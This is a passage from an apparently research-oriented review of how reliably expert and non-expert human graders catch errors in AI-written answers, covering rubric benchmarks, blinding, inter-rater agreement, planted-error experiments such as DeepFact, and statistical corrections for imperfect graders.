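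Fixed criteria are particularly weak at catching subtle misreadings, because they can penalise only errors that somebody foresaw. A physician would have to anticipate the claim "The trial showed that the drug does not prevent heart attacks" to write a criterion against it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and 70% of those criteria described content to include rather than avoid.

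Newer benchmarks use more criteria or more physicians per case. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* uses conversations written by physicians, and three or more physicians write and revise the criteria over three phases. It has only 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

### People who wrote the question

*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had experts grade answers to their own questions. Participants needed formal education in their field and at least three years' work in it. They wrote 2,177 questions across 32 fields, based on problems they had met at work or were curious about. The paper gives the number of experts as both 524 and 484. The smaller figure probably counts those who also graded answers, since 92% of the question writers did.

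Malaviya and colleagues had experts check answers sentence by sentence. The experts judged whether each sentence was true, whether the evidence supported it and whether the source was reliable, then corrected the text. This took an average of 13.8 minutes per answer, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence. They called just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". The researchers suggest that the short time may have made it hard for the experts to be confident.

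Someone who asks a question out of curiosity may know the field well without knowing the answer. Under the instructions, when the system supplied a passage from the source, these graders had to judge support from that passage alone, so a caveat elsewhere in the document would not count.

To check the graders, the researchers regraded answers to 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering and technology, fields in which they had expertise. For most types of label, they agreed with more than 85% of the graders' labels. They did not run this check in the other 30 fields.

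The superconductivity specialists in Guo and colleagues' study also wrote the questions they graded. So did the physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' 2026 study of blinding, discussed below.

### Authors and their own papers

For *Explaining Relationships Among Research Papers* (2024), doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers graded machine-written literature reviews. Each grader chose one of their own papers, or a closely related one, whose cited works they knew very well, and counted the inaccurate statements in each review written for it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues more recently used this design with NASA scientists.

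An author can spot a distortion of their paper even when it doesn't contradict the abstract, but very few people can grade a given answer this way. The 2024 team recruited colleagues, and about half of the papers were on language processing. Authors also have a stake in how others describe their work, and may object to a fair summary that plays it down.

A compromise is to let scientists choose papers close to their own research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI peer reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Candidates received a list of ten papers and picked those they felt qualified to judge. For each criticism in a review, they decided whether it was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Recruitment lasted from September 2025 to April 2026.

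### Testing whether a question needs an expert

A grader's credentials don't show that the task requires them. The GPQA study tested this by giving the same 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to specialists and to skilled people from outside the field. The outsiders could search the web freely and averaged more than 30 minutes per question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes found afterwards, while outsiders got 34%.

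Each question has four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, and *k* is the share they know, their expected accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Specialists answered about 53% of the questions correctly and outsiders about 12%. Half an hour with a search engine did little to narrow the gap, which is good evidence that answering the questions requires expertise.

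However, GPQA tests whether people can answer questions, not whether they can find errors in someone else's answer. A chemist who picks the right option when asked directly might still miss an error on the same point in a long report. Someone outside the field might notice that a cited paper contradicts an answer they could not have written themselves.

Models now answer these questions better than the specialists did. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, when the benchmark came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have levelled off near the top (*GPQA Diamond*), and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it under legacy evaluations.

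Artificial Analysis' page also says that PhD experts score 65% on the Diamond questions, but that figure is for the full set. Diamond includes only questions that both of the specialists who checked them answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so those specialists necessarily scored 100% on it. A reader would have to know how the subset was chosen to notice the error.

### What the work pays

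Published rates are low for specialist work. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per question, and their experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, so they earned $6.50 to $13 an hour. *ExpertQA* paid $15 an hour, or about $3.50 per answer. At that rate, grading all 2,177 answers would have cost roughly $7,500 before bonuses and platform fees.

Rates have not obviously risen since. *M2-Verify* paid US residents with graduate degrees $14 an hour in 2026, which is less than California's minimum wage and unlikely to attract a consultant cardiologist. These graders had completed about 2,500 earlier Prolific tasks on average, which suggests they were reliable platform workers but gives little indication of whether they still practised in their field.

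AI companies and benchmark makers can also buy expert work through specialised firms. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which the research firm SemiAnalysis used 14 such firms to produce 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. This is evidence that there is a market for writing expert tasks, but it doesn't show that there is one for grading answers. Reliable public figures on what specialists earn for grading are scarce, and none of the studies here varied pay to test whether higher pay raises the detection rate.

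### Checking the graders

Most teams rely on some combination of pilots, bonuses, blinding and repeated grading. A pilot removes people who misunderstand the instructions or give careless answers. It is a weaker test of expertise, because the people judging the pilot may not be experts in the subject themselves. Sachdeva and colleagues work on language technology, yet they selected graders in physics, history and law partly by judging whether the graders' comments were factually correct.

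Hidden items with known answers avoid this problem. Researchers mix in statements whose verdict is already certain, without telling the graders which ones, and calculate each grader's detection and false-alarm rates. DeepFact tested specialists with such items.

Sachdeva and colleagues paid bonuses for good work, whereas Malaviya and colleagues paid them to people who needed longer than expected, which at least removes a reason to hurry. A bonus for every error found would encourage false alarms, unless graders were also penalized for flagging sound statements hidden among the others.

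#### Blinding

Graders may be harsher or kinder if they know a machine wrote an answer. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI-written health information for patients, reports that researchers in this field accept blinding and agreement statistics as good practice.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) compared blinded and unblinded assessments by five physicians at an Israeli hospital. In the first stage, the physicians put 25 dilemmas about their own patients to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing which system wrote each. In the second, blinded stage, they submitted 25 new dilemmas and received four answers to each in the same format, three from the AI systems and one that a researcher had prepared by hand. The median score for AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages.

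Blinding may still make a difference, because either of two other changes between the stages could have hidden its effect. The physicians questioned the systems themselves only in the first stage, and the dilemmas differed between stages. In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers significantly higher on three of eight questions, including reliability, but not overall.

About 65% of the references from one system, GPT-o1, did not exist, while OpenEvidence, a medical system, invented none. The physicians' satisfaction barely reflected this difference. None of the eight questions asked about references, and Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not measure whether the medical advice was accurate, so the result shows how satisfied the physicians were, not how well they could find errors. Still, researchers who use physicians' ratings to measure quality could miss hundreds of invented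 references.

Blinding matters most when the researchers have a commercial interest. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) work at the company that built two of the three models they tested in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*. Doctors who didn't know which model had written each answer preferred the company's small model to GPT-4o on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. Blinding prevents brand loyalty from affecting these verdicts, but the company's team still designed the tasks and assembled the panel.

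#### Several graders and a final verdict

If several people grade a statement, the researchers need a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three graders each have a detection rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and make their mistakes independently:

| A statement counts as flawed if | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single grader flags it | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| At least two of three flag it | 0.65 | 0.03 |
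| At least one of three flags it | 0.94 | 0.27 |

A majority vote among graders mainly removes false alarms and does little to help detect errors. It suits subtle misreadings poorly, because the only grader who notices one may be the one who knows the topic. Treating a statement as wrong if any grader flags it catches far more errors, but it also flags over a quarter of sound statements.

An adjudicator can keep most of the benefit by checking every flagged statement against the source and hearing the grader's reasons before deciding. This works only if the adjudicator can follow those reasons, and it cannot catch an error that all three graders missed.

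### Agreement with a shared blind spot

The table assumes independent mistakes, but graders with similar training tend to miss the same things. Take 200 statements, of which 160 are sound, 20 contain plain errors and 20 contain subtle misreadings. Two graders, Ana and Ben, each flag 19 of the plain errors and 3 sound statements. Neither notices any of the subtle misreadings. Their verdicts might look like this:

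| | Ben flags it | Ben passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana flags it | 20 | 2 |
| Ana passes it | 2 | 176 |

The two graders agree on 196 of 200 statements, so *p*ₒ = 0.98. Each flags 11% of statements, so chance agreement is *p*ₑ = 0.11² + 0.89² = 0.804, and kappa is 0.90, which is almost perfect by the usual standards. Yet each has a detection rate of only 19/40 (0.475), and all 20 subtle misreadings are among the 176 statements that both passed.

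A third hypothetical grader, Chloe, specializes in the exact topic. She gives the same verdicts as Ana, except that she also catches 16 of the subtle misreadings. Her detection rate is 35/40, or 0.875, but her kappa with Ana is 0.69. A researcher who treats disagreement as a sign of poor work might drop Chloe, the best of the three graders.

LLM judges can share blind spots too. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) found that a leading model without calibration agreed much less with the expert consensus, and that rewriting the prompt did not close the gap. This evidence cannot rule out a blind spot that the experts share, because it uses their consensus as the standard.

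### Too few people with the right knowledge

Experts know only part of their own profession's subject matter. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, had four to six clinicians independently write reference answers to each question. The panel included gynaecological oncologists, fertility nurses and orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training. A qualified orthopaedic surgeon may not know which ovarian cancer trial results later research has overturned.

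There is little direct evidence on how much a grader's specialty matters. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench's physicians disagreed less when grading within their specialty. The data did not list specialties, so the researchers inferred each physician's from the cases that person usually graded, which they warn could easily have hidden a real effect. Less disagreement would not prove better detection, as Ana and Ben show.

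Graders may also use AI themselves. Someone paid a few dollars to check ten unfamiliar claims has a reason to paste them into a chatbot. Their verdicts would then miss the errors the chatbot misses, and would tend to agree with an LLM judge, making it look better. Sachdeva and colleagues inspected their graders' written explanations for signs of AI use. This check is harder when graders only tick "supported", and graders who write explanations can reword a chatbot's reasoning. How often paid experts use chatbots this way is unknown.

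### How many studies use domain experts

The most often quoted figure comes from an old survey by van der Lee and colleagues, cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, in which only 28% of studies that evaluated machine-written text with human graders used domain experts. *SPHERE* (2025) found a similar share, with 3 of 13 language-processing papers with user evaluations (23%) recruiting domain experts. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%.

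Medical studies are better at using expert graders. Of the 33 studies in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* that compared models with human labels, 22 used labels from clinicians and 10 used labels from trained non-experts, such as medical students. The review of AI-written health information found clinical experts in nearly every study, typically in panels of two to five. Small panels are common elsewhere too. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers with human evaluation and found a median of three graders.

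These counts depend on what each paper calls an expert. In the *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* sample, 29% of papers did not describe the graders' backgrounds. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which evaluates a system for writing literature surveys, would be included in a count of papers that mention domain experts, and it is unusually open about what it means by the term. Its three "domain experts" were AI researchers who graded surveys on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science, and nobody asked them to verify every technical claim.

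## Planted errors as a test of expert graders

Ana and Ben's shared blind spot was visible only because the example came with an answer key. Natural answers have no key, so researchers know which statements their graders flagged but can't tell an error that every grader passed from a sound statement.

Comparing the graders with each other doesn't solve this. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice. The fewer animals from the first catch that reappear in the second, the larger the estimate. Ana and Ben each found 19 errors and had at least 18 in common, so this method gives an estimate of at most 19 × 19/18, or about 20, when there were actually 40. The method works only if each grader has some chance of catching every error, and neither had any chance of catching the subtle misreadings.

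Researchers can supply the missing answer key by planting errors themselves. Mixing these errors with statements known to be sound lets them measure both the detection rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*.

### The journal experiments

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers this way. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of the subject, no reviewer spotted more than five.

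In a larger trial ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues randomised 607 *BMJ* reviewers to test whether training helped them find errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the trial used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added, and each paper had 418 to 522 reviewers. On average, reviewers reported about three of the nine major errors. A Cochrane review concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

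These experiments probably understate how many errors the reviewers could detect. A referee who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and has little reason to list the other eight. To measure what graders can detect, researchers have to ask them for a verdict on each statement.

### DeepFact's hidden tests

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested expert graders by planting errors in reports by deep research agents. The graders were PhD students who had published as first authors in the field they graded. Each proposed six research questions from their own specialty, received a report on each, and chose the three they felt most confident checking, one from each of three AI systems. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five graders, one each for control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

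The graders judged about 40 sentences per report. Huang and colleagues sampled sentences that were central to the report's argument, and favoured ones that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The graders called each sentence supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and one bad detail was enough to fail the whole sentence. They had to weigh each sentence against the wider literature as well as the cited source, which was harder than checking only whether the source supported it.

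The 621 sentences included 143 hidden tests, of which 120 had a planted error and 23 were sound. The graders knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay, about $30 an hour on average. This gave them a reason to be careful and perhaps suspicious.

Huang and colleagues based the planted errors on mistakes they had seen deep research agents make. They sorted them by the stage of research at which they arise:

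| Stage | Original sentence | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | One paper showed how mobile DNA spreads antibiotic resistance in soil, and another found that resistance genes native to soil bacteria are less mobile | The two papers change places |
| Analysing them | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalising | Perseverance was "among the factors" linked to better listening scores in language learners | Perseverance was the "primary factor", with little influence from motivation or age |

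The third example is a subtle misreading as defined here. The first is closer to a wrong-paper citation, and the collection group also includes citations to works that don't exist. Huang and colleagues don't report results separately for the three groups, so their figures cover a mix of errors, including some that a non-expert could catch by opening the source.

Working without AI help, the graders got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. They had reported high confidence in their verdicts.

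#### What 60.8% accuracy implies

Because 120 of the 143 tests contained errors, the experts' accuracy depends mostly on how many planted errors they caught. A grader who called every sentence unsupported would have scored 84% on these tests but been useless on the rest of the sample, where most sentences were sound. The comparison therefore doesn't make the experts worse than no grader at all.

The detection rate isn't reported, but it can be bounded. An accuracy of 60.8% is 87 right answers out of 143. Suppose that "inconclusive" and "contradictory" both count as flagging an error. If the experts passed all 23 sound sentences, the other 64 right answers must be planted errors. Each sound sentence they wrongly flagged means one more planted error caught:

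| Sound sentences wrongly flagged | False-alarm rate *f* | Planted errors caught | Detection rate *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 23 | 0% | 64 of 120 | 53.3% |
| 1 of 23 | 4.3% | 65 of 120 | 54.2% |
| 5 of 23 | 21.7% | 69 of 120 | 57.5% |
| 23 of 23 | 100% | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |

The true rate is probably near the top of the table, because the sound tests were easy, such as a single statistic with a citation that supported it, and specialists are unlikely to have rejected many of them. If so, specialists missed a little under half of the planted errors in their own specialty.

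This estimate could be too low, because Huang and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the two negative verdicts when they scored the experts, as they did for AI models. If experts lost the point for answering "inconclusive" when the key had "contradictory", they noticed more errors than the table indicates. Pooling seems more likely, since Huang and colleagues call the planted sentences simply "unsupported".

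The experts probably missed these errors, rather than noticing them and disagreeing that they were errors. About a month later, Huang and colleagues revealed the tests and how they had made them, and the experts confirmed all but one of the 143 verdicts (99.3%). People do tend to agree with an answer key, but experts who had considered the sentences and found them defensible would surely have objected more than once.

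Five people are too few to establish how good specialists are in general, and these five were all students. Huang and colleagues chose students because more senior researchers had often paid less attention to fine detail in pilot checks. The same pilots suggested that even small mismatches of expertise matter. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval-augmented generation, and vice versa. Huang and colleagues give no numbers for either observation.

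### Experts as judges of disputes

The second half of the study gave the same experts an easier job. Huang and colleagues call the procedure Audit-then-Score, and each round goes as follows:

1. An AI verifier searches the literature and gives its own verdict on every sentence, with written reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the one on record, it submits those reasons as a challenge.
3. The expert compares the challenge with the existing verdict and reasons, and accepts whichever has the better evidence.
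4. Accepted changes go into the record, and the verifier receives its score against the revised version.

The experts began with their own unaided verdicts and then audited three verifiers of increasing strength. They didn't know how good each verifier was, and Huang and colleagues warned them that both the AI's verdicts and their own contained mistakes. The hidden tests stayed in place throughout:

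| Round | Verifier | Hidden tests right |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | none | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

DeepFact-Eval is the team's own verifier. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and then runs follow-up queries on each one, because a summary may leave out the detail needed to reach a verdict.

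Auditing also took less expert time than starting from scratch. The number of sentences that needed an expert's attention fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and then 182, and the three audits took about a third of the experts' time. Experts still need to settle enough of the disputes, though. When Huang and colleagues replayed the data as if the experts had settled only a random quarter of the disputes in each round, accuracy after three rounds was 76.2%.

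### Why accuracy rose

The experts might simply have deferred to the AI. The results of the first audit make it possible to check, because Huang and colleagues report how often the expert and the verifier were right before the audit and what the expert decided afterwards. Converted from percentages into numbers of tests, the results are:

| Expert alone | AI verifier | Expert after the audit | Tests |
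|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The verifier was right on 104 of the 143 tests, or 72.7%. The experts would have scored the same if they had adopted all its verdicts, but they scored 80.4%. On the 63 tests where only the verifier or only the expert was right at first, the experts ended up with the right verdict 51 times. They would have been right 40 times if they had always deferred and 23 times if they had never changed their minds. Deference alone therefore can't explain the first rise.

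Greater suspicion might explain part of it. An expert who settled every dispute in favour of "unsupported", without reading any reasons, would have been right in at least 40 of the 63 disputed tests, and possibly many more, because at most 23 were sound. The experts may have learned from the first few challenges that the reports contained more errors than they had thought, and lowered their threshold for answering "unsupported". Separate results for sound and planted tests would show whether false alarms also rose, but Huang and colleagues report only the combined accuracy.

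Repeated exposure is harder to rule out. The same people saw many of the same sentences up to four times, and no group reviewed them again without AI evidence. In the table, all 32 corrections came on tests where the verifier was right, and none of the 16 errors it shared with the expert was corrected. This is weak evidence against repeated exposure, because the procedure reopens a sentence only when the expert and the verifier disagree, so the experts probably never took a second look at those 16.

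An expert who is challenged also learns where to look, which helped the scientists at NASA even though their checklist contained no evidence. Researchers could separate this effect from the effect of the reasons by telling one group of experts only that a sentence is in dispute and showing another group the reasons as well.

Better evidence from the AI is still the most plausible main cause. Accuracy rose as the verifiers improved, although the number of exposures also rose. Huang and colleagues also had the three verifiers audit each other, and every pairing scored higher than the audited verifier had on its own. It made little difference whether the stronger verifier did the auditing. They conclude that the available evidence limits the result more than the auditor's skill in judging it. This fits the experts' results, since most of their gains came from material they had not found themselves.

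After the third audit, 13 of the 143 tests still had the wrong verdict. An audit can't correct an error that both the expert and the verifier accept unless it brings in a better verifier that disputes the error.

### Misquoted citations in real papers

Planted errors can also test AI reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They chose papers newer than the training data of every model they used, so no model could have detected a change from having been trained on the original.

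The errors were of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues such as contradictions), each at three levels of severity. The citation errors left the reference untouched and changed what the paper said about it, so most of them are misreadings of a real and relevant source. These examples come from the astrophysics papers:

| Severity | Original | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
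| Subtle | An earlier study put the share of metal-rich stars with a cold Jupiter (a distant giant planet) at 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Clear | Neutrino searches give competitive limits on dark matter "for several leptonic channels" | The restriction is gone, so the limits seem to apply to every channel |
| Blatant | A known limit is the upper bound on the energy of cosmic-ray protons | It is the lower bound |

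Twelve AI reviewers then read the altered papers. Some were single models with a one-sentence request for a referee report, some had long instructions on what to check, and some could run code or fetch papers. Three other models decided by majority whether each review had identified each error. The table gives average detection rates for citations and numbers, leaving out reviewers that found almost nothing:

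| Planted error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, astrophysics | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Citations, machine learning | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers, astrophysics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Numbers, machine learning | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

Each rate for citations is based on 15 errors, so small differences mean little, but the gap between citations and numbers is much too large to be due to chance. An altered number usually conflicts with another number in the same paper, whereas a misquoted citation conflicts only with the cited paper, which the reviewer may not have opened. On average, the reviewers missed three-quarters of the blatant citation errors in astrophysics.

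Opening the cited papers helped only where the AI reviewer had not already learned their contents. Skepthical, a reviewer built by the same team, has to retrieve the papers behind the claims it selects. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a general coding agent, could also open the papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53.3% of the errors, no better than two models that worked from memory with detailed instructions and caught 57.8%.

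To investigate this difference, Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude classify the citation errors. Claude judged that someone familiar with the field could reject 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning without opening the source, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also did better in machine learning on errors that did require the source, apparently because they had more knowledge of its literature. This resembles the difference between experts and other readers, except that here the same model has expert knowledge in one field and lacks it in the other.

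Claude Opus 4.7 also did better with detailed instructions, catching 57.8% of the citation errors in machine learning, compared with 13.3% when given a one-sentence request. Skepthical's main weakness was choosing which claims to check. It verifies at most 13 per paper, and most of the errors its citation check missed were in claims it never selected.

These rates aren't comparable with the DeepFact experts' rate of about 53%, because those experts had to judge every sentence. The AI reviewers, like the *BMJ* reviewers, read a whole paper and chose what to mention.

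#### How far to trust the scoring

To check the three-model panel, one of the researchers judged the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which system had written each review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions (kappa 0.91). In all five disagreements, the panel had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

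Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of a reviewer's flags on unaltered papers that were clearly wrong, which is different from the false-alarm rate *f*. This share was below 10% for most systems, and 3 of 106 for Skepthical in astrophysics. Calculating *f* would require dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of sound statements in the papers, which nobody counted. The panel either confirmed Skepthical's other 103 flags or couldn't decide, a reminder that the unaltered papers also contained errors.

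### Correcting an error rate for imperfect graders

Once a study has measured *s* and *f*, it can correct its error rate for what the graders missed. As before, if a share *p* of statements is flawed, graders on average flag a share

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

The first term counts the flawed statements they catch, and the second counts the sound ones they wrongly flag. Multiplying out gives *q* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*), and so

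*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose that graders as good as DeepFact's experts flag 15% of the statements in a set of AI answers. In the case where they wrongly flagged one sound sentence in 23, *s* is about 0.54 and *f* about 0.04. Then

*p* = (0.15 − 0.04) / (0.54 − 0.04) = 0.11/0.50 = 0.22.

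The answers contain nearly 50% more errors than the graders reported. In every 1,000 statements, the graders miss about 101 errors and wrongly flag about 31 correct statements, so the two kinds of mistake partly offset each other.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, *f*. It would be 28% with *f* = 0 and 11% with *f* = 0.10, and the second figure is lower than the rate the graders reported. DeepFact's data can't distinguish between these values of *f*, because even a known count of one false alarm in 23 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere up to about 22%. The correction therefore requires a test with enough sound statements as well as planted errors. A study needs about 370 sound statements to measure a false-alarm rate of 4% to within two points.

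The corrected error rate becomes less reliable as *s* approaches *f*, because the formula divides any sampling error in *q* by *s* − *f*. If graders flag 15% of 400 statements, the margin of error on *q* is about 3.5 percentage points. The margin on the corrected rate is then 7 points when *s* − *f* = 0.50 and 35 points when *s* − *f* = 0.10. When *s* = *f*, graders flag sound and flawed statements equally often, so *q* equals *f* whatever the true error rate is, and the formula divides by zero. An impossible result, such as a negative error rate, means that chance has distorted the figures or that the assumed *s* and *f* don't apply to these graders and statements.

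### Planted errors and natural ones

The correction assumes that graders catch natural errors at the same rate as planted ones. Ana, for example, caught 19 of 20 plain errors but none of the 20 subtle misreadings. If a researcher tested her only with plain planted errors, her measured detection rate would be 0.95. She flagged 22 of the 200 statements, 3 of them wrongly, so the uncorrected error rate would be 11% and the formula would lower it to about 10%. The true rate was 20%. The estimate would be too low because the test contained no subtle misreadings.

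Real tests may have the same bias. Huang and colleagues designed theirs so that they could build it with little knowledge of each field, by altering a sentence and confirming that the alteration was wrong. This makes a test practical to build, but it favours errors that a non-specialist can think of. For example, someone can change "one in 1,000" to "one in 300" without knowing any microbiology, but to write "The trial showed that the drug does not prevent heart attacks" and know that it is wrong, they would have to ask how many heart attacks the trial could have recorded.

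Some natural errors are copied accurately from a source that misread an earlier work. In one report that Huang and colleagues examined, an agent wrote that some research proposes training special models to score long texts. The paper it cited does say this and credits the idea to an earlier work, but the earlier work trained no such model and used existing ones as judges. DeepFact-Eval accepted the agent's sentence, and a human checker rejected it only after going back to the earlier work. Someone who plants errors by distorting correct sentences will not produce an error like this.

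In other ways planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. An edit can clash with the text around it, since the rest of the report still reflects the original. The graders in DeepFact also saw many errors. Besides the 120 planted ones, 27% of the remaining sentences were unsupported, so about two sentences in five were flawed. Someone who expects frequent errors probably reads more carefully than someone who has just passed 50 sound sentences in a row.

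There is some evidence that experts also miss errors that were not planted. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from the experts' labels on 90 of 200 sentences from ExpertQA, the study in which professionals graded answers to their own questions. Huang and colleagues set aside 14 of the 90 that made no checkable claim and had a second group of experts judge 30 of the others without seeing either verdict. The new verdicts matched DeepFact-Eval's in 28 cases. One disputed sentence, which an expert had approved, said that an in-memory database keeps its data entirely in memory and does not save it to disk, although many such databases do save to disk. The second group could use search engines and AI tools, which may have drawn their verdicts towards the AI's.

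The scientific dataset SciFact contains an example much closer to the heart attack sentence. It labels the claim that the gene *CHEK2* "is not associated with breast cancer" as supported by a Swedish study. That study found no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but women with breast cancer had 2.26 times the odds of carrying one rare variant, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 5.15. The study was too small to settle the question for that variant, and other research has since established that such variants raise the risk.

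Existing data should allow a direct comparison of detection rates for planted and natural errors. The DeepFact experts judged 478 sentences that were not hidden tests, first alone and then through three audits. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the experts caught natural errors in their first verdicts, but comparing those verdicts with the final ones would give that rate, at least for errors that somebody eventually found.

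## Experts and non-experts judging the same answers

The experts in DeepFact missed a little under half of the errors planted in their own specialties. Nobody knows how much their expertise helped, because no non-experts took the same test. GPQA compared specialists with outsiders, but both groups answered questions instead of looking for errors. The spot check in OpenBioRQ had a non-expert reader but no specialist.

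### What a clean comparison needs

A clean comparison needs the same statements, sources, time and instructions for both groups, and an answer key that doesn't come from the participating experts. Otherwise, the experts would score 100% by definition. In the 2025 study *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, three experts and a group of crowd workers rated the same conversations using the same criteria, scale and questions. But the reference was the experts' own median rating, so the study measures how closely the crowd agreed with the experts, not whether either group was right.

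Vague instructions cause another problem, because experts and laypeople asked for the "better" answer may judge different qualities. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) compare the criteria that domain experts, lay users and LLMs set for judging a model's output in nutrition and teaching. Pooling existing data doesn't isolate the effect of expertise if the tasks also differ. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 LLM judges on 20 sets of human judgments, some by experts and some by non-experts, but the tasks ranged from translation to dialogue.

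Researchers can't assign expertise at random, and specialists differ from crowd workers in more than knowledge. They may be more patient or more used to reading closely. One solution is to have cardiologists and geologists both grade answers about heart trials and about earthquakes, so that each group serves as the non-experts on the other's subject. If each group does better only on its own subject, knowledge is the likely reason. If one group does better on both, it is probably more careful.

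Experts and non-experts could judge the same answer differently for several reasons. Suppose a trial was too small to rule out a benefit, and a non-expert approves the sentence "The trial showed that the drug does not prevent heart attacks". The rater may not know that a trial that small can't support this claim, may not have opened the paper, or may have trusted the sentence because it is clear and confident. The first problem calls for different raters, the second for more time and better access to the paper, and the third perhaps only for a warning or a plainer format.

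### Graduates and crowd workers

Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Style Over Substance*. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but misspelt or ungrammatical. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, such as advice to sleep for ten hours.

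Judges saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. The 377 crowd workers judged all 5,280 pairs, and 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200 with the same instructions. These experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, but Wu and Aji had removed questions that required specialist knowledge, so "graduates" is a better name for them here.

Wu and Aji summarised the choices with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every player (here, every kind of answer) starts with the same rating, gains points for winning and loses them for losing, and an unexpected result moves the rating further. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first has an expected score of

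*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. Among crowd workers, correct answers had a rating of 1091 and answers with several major errors 1025. The difference of 66 points gives an expected score of 0.59, so the correct answer should win about 59% of the time if ties count as half a win. Among graduates the ratings were 1162 and 892, which gives 83%.

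The table converts more of the ratings in the same way. Each percentage is the expected score of the first answer against the second:

| First answer | Second answer | Crowd workers | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One minor error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Correct | About three minor errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Correct | About three major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
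| Correct, half as long | About three major errors, full length | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Correct, bad grammar | About three major errors, good grammar | 49% | 78% | 37% | 39% |

The graduates' advantage is large for major errors and almost disappears for a single minor one. Their percentages are rough, because 200 comparisons spread over 66 possible pairings leave only about three per pairing. But a near-tie at 54% is no evidence that these judges could pick out one wrong detail in a 100-word answer.

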